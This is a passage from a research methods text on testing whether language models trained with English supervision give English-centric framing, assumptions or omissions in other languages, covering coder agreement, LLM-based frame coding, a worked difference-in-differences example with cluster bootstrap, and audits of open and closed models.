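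Kappa also depends on when researchers calculate it. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two coders looked for seven frames in 100 news articles and reached an average kappa of 0.57. They discussed the articles they disagreed on, recoded them and reached 0.84. The higher figure shows that they could settle their differences, but 0.57 is a better guide to how a new coder would do with the same instructions.

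Agreement across languages needs a different measure, because the usual ones only compare people who coded the same texts. Stefanovitch and Piskorski propose finding similar sentences in different languages and comparing their labels. This suits short passages better than frames, which often extend over a whole article. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* instead suggests comparing a model's frame labels for 30 events covered in several languages. In its illustration, kappa is 0.72 for English and French but 0.51 for English and Arabic, which it treats as a warning about the Arabic labels. But Arabic newspapers may really frame those events differently, so low agreement could be correct. With only 30 events, the gap could also be due to chance. Giving both teams of coders translations of the same texts would be a cleaner check.

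The three-version test mostly avoids this problem because all its summaries are in Turkish, which also makes blind coding easier. The coders receive the summaries in random order and aren't told which version wrote each one. Stiff wording might still give away the English version, so the researchers should ask the coders at the end to guess which version wrote each summary. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding worked.

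### Language models as coders

Human coding is expensive, so recent projects use language models to detect frames in text that other models wrote. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied 15,499 English summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it presented the event through a recognizable interpretation. In one example, a person wrote that donkey and water buffalo meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary described a "growing scandal".

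The large models often framed more than the human writers did. Systems fine-tuned on the BBC summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 points lower than their counterparts without that training. The summaries used for fine-tuning can therefore affect how much a model frames, which gives the three-version design some support. But the benchmark covers only English and doesn't identify which frame a summary uses, so it can't show whether the frame is English-centric.

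Its method of correcting the automatic labels is useful, however. An expert labeled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert in uncertain cases. Of the summaries that the models had called framed, 77.8 percent were framed according to the experts, and so were 16.3 percent of those that the models had called not framed. If the models call a share $q$ of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is

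$$0.778q + 0.163(1-q) = 0.163 + 0.615q$$

A raw difference of 10 points between two systems thus shrinks to about 6. The formula assumes that the models make the same kinds of errors for every system. In the Turkish test, they might make more errors on the native version's summaries, since local frames are less familiar to them. The researchers would need a human-coded sample from each version and a separate correction for each.

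Automatic coders can also find too many frames. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an audit of French headlines from 2022 to 2025, compared language models' combined labels with people's labels. The models found threat framing in 86 percent of the headlines where people found it, but people agreed with only 42 percent of the models' threat labels. In CulturalNB, the choice of judge affected the results more than the choice of model.

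It takes less work to translate every text into English and use an English frame detector. Afzal and Nakov (2023) entered such a system in the SemEval task and came fourth in Greek and third in Georgian, with F1 scores of 53 and 56 percent. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of frames found. This method is poorly suited to testing for English-centric framing because translation can remove differences in tone, and the detector learned what counts as a frame from English articles.

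Two other recent projects examine framing in model-written text, but neither compares a frame with what readers of another language would expect. *Not What, But How* (2026) labeled about 1.1 million answers to subjective questions from Reddit, which it mapped to seven countries. The labels cover features such as generalization and humanlike language. It found that each model has its own style, which persists in the subsets of countries and subjects the paper examined. *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) examines whether models that seem centrist when they label political news also seem centrist when they write it.

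### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The native and English versions summarize the same Turkish articles, and coders check which facts from the readers' lists are missing.

| | Local facts omitted | Other facts omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Native version | 30% | 20% |
| English version | 38% | 21% |
| Difference | 8 points | 1 point |

The English version omits slightly more of everything, so the 8 points overstate the effect on local facts. Subtracting the general increase gives the difference in differences:

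$$D = (38 - 30) - (21 - 20) = 7 \text{ points}$$

This subtraction is in percentage points, so a model that raised every omission rate by the same proportion would also produce a small $D$, because the local rate starts higher. Here, other omissions rose by a twentieth, from 20 to 21 percent. The same proportional rise would take local omissions from 30 to 31.5 percent, well below the observed 38 percent, so most of the effect remains.

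Next, the researchers need to know how easily chance could produce such a result. If each of the four percentages comes from $n$ independent facts, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

where the $p_i$ are the four omission rates. With 600 facts per cell, this gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.210 + 0.236 + 0.160 + 0.166}{600}} \approx 0.036$$

or 3.6 points. The 95 percent interval is $7 \pm 1.96 \times 3.6$, which runs from just below 0 to 14 points. The result is therefore compatible with no effect and also with a large one. With 1,200 facts per cell, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the interval runs from about 2 to 12.

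Researchers should calculate the test's statistical power before collecting data. If the true effect is 7 points, a test with 600 facts per cell will detect it only about half the time, while one with 1,200 will detect it nearly four times in five.

### Why facts from one article are not independent

These figures assume that each fact is independent evidence. But a summary may lose several facts from the same article at once if it is very short or if the model misunderstood the article.

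Suppose the 1,200 local facts come from 200 articles, with six facts each, and omissions within an article have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of an omission rate then grows by a factor of

$$1 + (6 - 1) \times 0.2 = 2$$

The 1,200 facts are worth only 600 independent ones. If the same applied to the other cells, the interval would include zero again.

However, both versions summarize the same articles. Where an article is hard to summarize, both versions will probably omit more, and the subtraction cancels much of that shared difficulty. The simple formula ignores this too, so the true interval could be wider or narrower than it suggests. The researchers can account for both effects by resampling whole articles, a method called the cluster bootstrap:

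1. Draw 200 articles at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each article drawn, keep all its local and other facts and the summaries by both versions.
3. Recalculate the four omission rates and the difference in differences.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

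Resampling single facts would break up the articles and bring back the original mistake.

This interval accounts for the choice of articles but not for random variation between training runs. Suppose the researchers train each version five times, and the five pairs of runs give effects of 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 points. The average is 7, and every effect is positive. If the effects were instead −8, 1, 7, 14 and 21 points, the average would still be 7, but another set of runs might well show no effect.

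### A reduced test for open models

Few groups can pay for thousands of new examples in each target language. A cheaper test uses a model whose developer has published the base model, the version after SFT and the final assistant. Researchers give all three the same Turkish articles and calculate how much more often each omits local facts than other facts. If the gap is 10 percentage points in the base model and 17 in both later versions, it grew during SFT.

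All three models should get the same prompt. It should include a few worked examples, because base models often fail to give a usable answer, as in CROQ. The examples should be original Turkish texts on unrelated subjects, so that they don't introduce an English frame.

Like any comparison of training stages, this test can't isolate the language of the examples. If the developer has also published the SFT data, researchers can test the effect of language with little extra work by fine-tuning the base model once on the English examples and once on a translation of them. This gives two of the three versions without any new writing. A small set of native examples, compared with equally small English and translated sets, would add the third, although only a large effect would be visible.

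### A reduced test for closed models

Wang and Suresh's audit shows how to test closed models. They asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, about 60 legal and administrative topics in English and Chinese, using three different system prompts (instructions that developers place before the user's message). A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers in random order, without seeing the models' names, and recorded which country each answer assumed. A second person recoded 150 of the answers, and the agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.78.

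When Wang and Suresh told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 percent of the answers to English prompts assumed the United States, and 53.3 percent of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed China. Across all three system prompts, the four American models assumed the United States in less than 1 percent of their Chinese answers. This is evidence against a default to the United States in Chinese answers, at least for these topics.

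Many answers named no country, including 49 percent of the American models' Chinese answers without a system prompt. Labeling answers by country can't show how these answers frame the subject. A fuller audit would add the fact lists and frame codes written by local readers. It would also mix answers by local writers with the models' answers, so that coders could judge both by the same standard.

The answers aren't independent here either, because each topic and model appears many times. Wang and Suresh therefore resampled whole topics and models, keeping the English and Chinese answers together. The effect of language remained clear in every group.

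An audit of a finished model can't show why its answers are English-centric. The cause could even be the translation of the prompts or hidden instructions from the vendor. A tester who finds such answers in a closed model can report how common they are and which users they affect, but can't attribute them to English supervision.

### Which test detects what

The table covers the main types of test, including fact lists and frame codes, which researchers can use in an audit or a training experiment.

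| Family of tests | What it detects | What it misses | Can it show that English supervision was the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of model internals | English-like processing, but none of the three faults directly | The content of the finished answer | No |
| Three-version training experiment | Assumptions, framing and omissions, if it uses local questions, frame codes and fact lists | Effects that appear only in other models or with other data | Yes, for the model and data tested |
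| Transfer-localization plane | Assumptions | Framing and omissions | Only with a native version for comparison |
| Comparison of training stages | Assumptions, and the other two if coders check for them | Which feature of a stage mattered | No, only the stage at which a fault grew |
| Audit of training data | Possible sources of a fault | Whether the model learned it | No |
| Parallel prompts that name no country | Assumptions | Framing and omissions, unless there is a local standard | No |
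| CulturalNB | Generic or foreign replacements for local knowledge | Defaults when the prompt mentions no culture | No |
| Value surveys | Foreign defaults in stated opinions | Framing and omissions in ordinary answers | No |
| Counts of named foods, books or people, as in MAKIEval | Assumptions | A foreign frame that uses local names | No |
| Scenarios with unspoken norms | Omissions | How the answer explains the norm | No |
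| Translated tests | Gaps in knowledge that should be the same everywhere | Local subjects absent from the English original | No |
| Fact lists by local readers | Omissions | Slanted wording | Only within a training experiment |
| Frame codes by local readers | Framing | Frames and facts outside the codes | Only within a training experiment |
| Tests with retrieved documents | Preferences for sources that can set the frame | Assumptions the model makes without documents | No |
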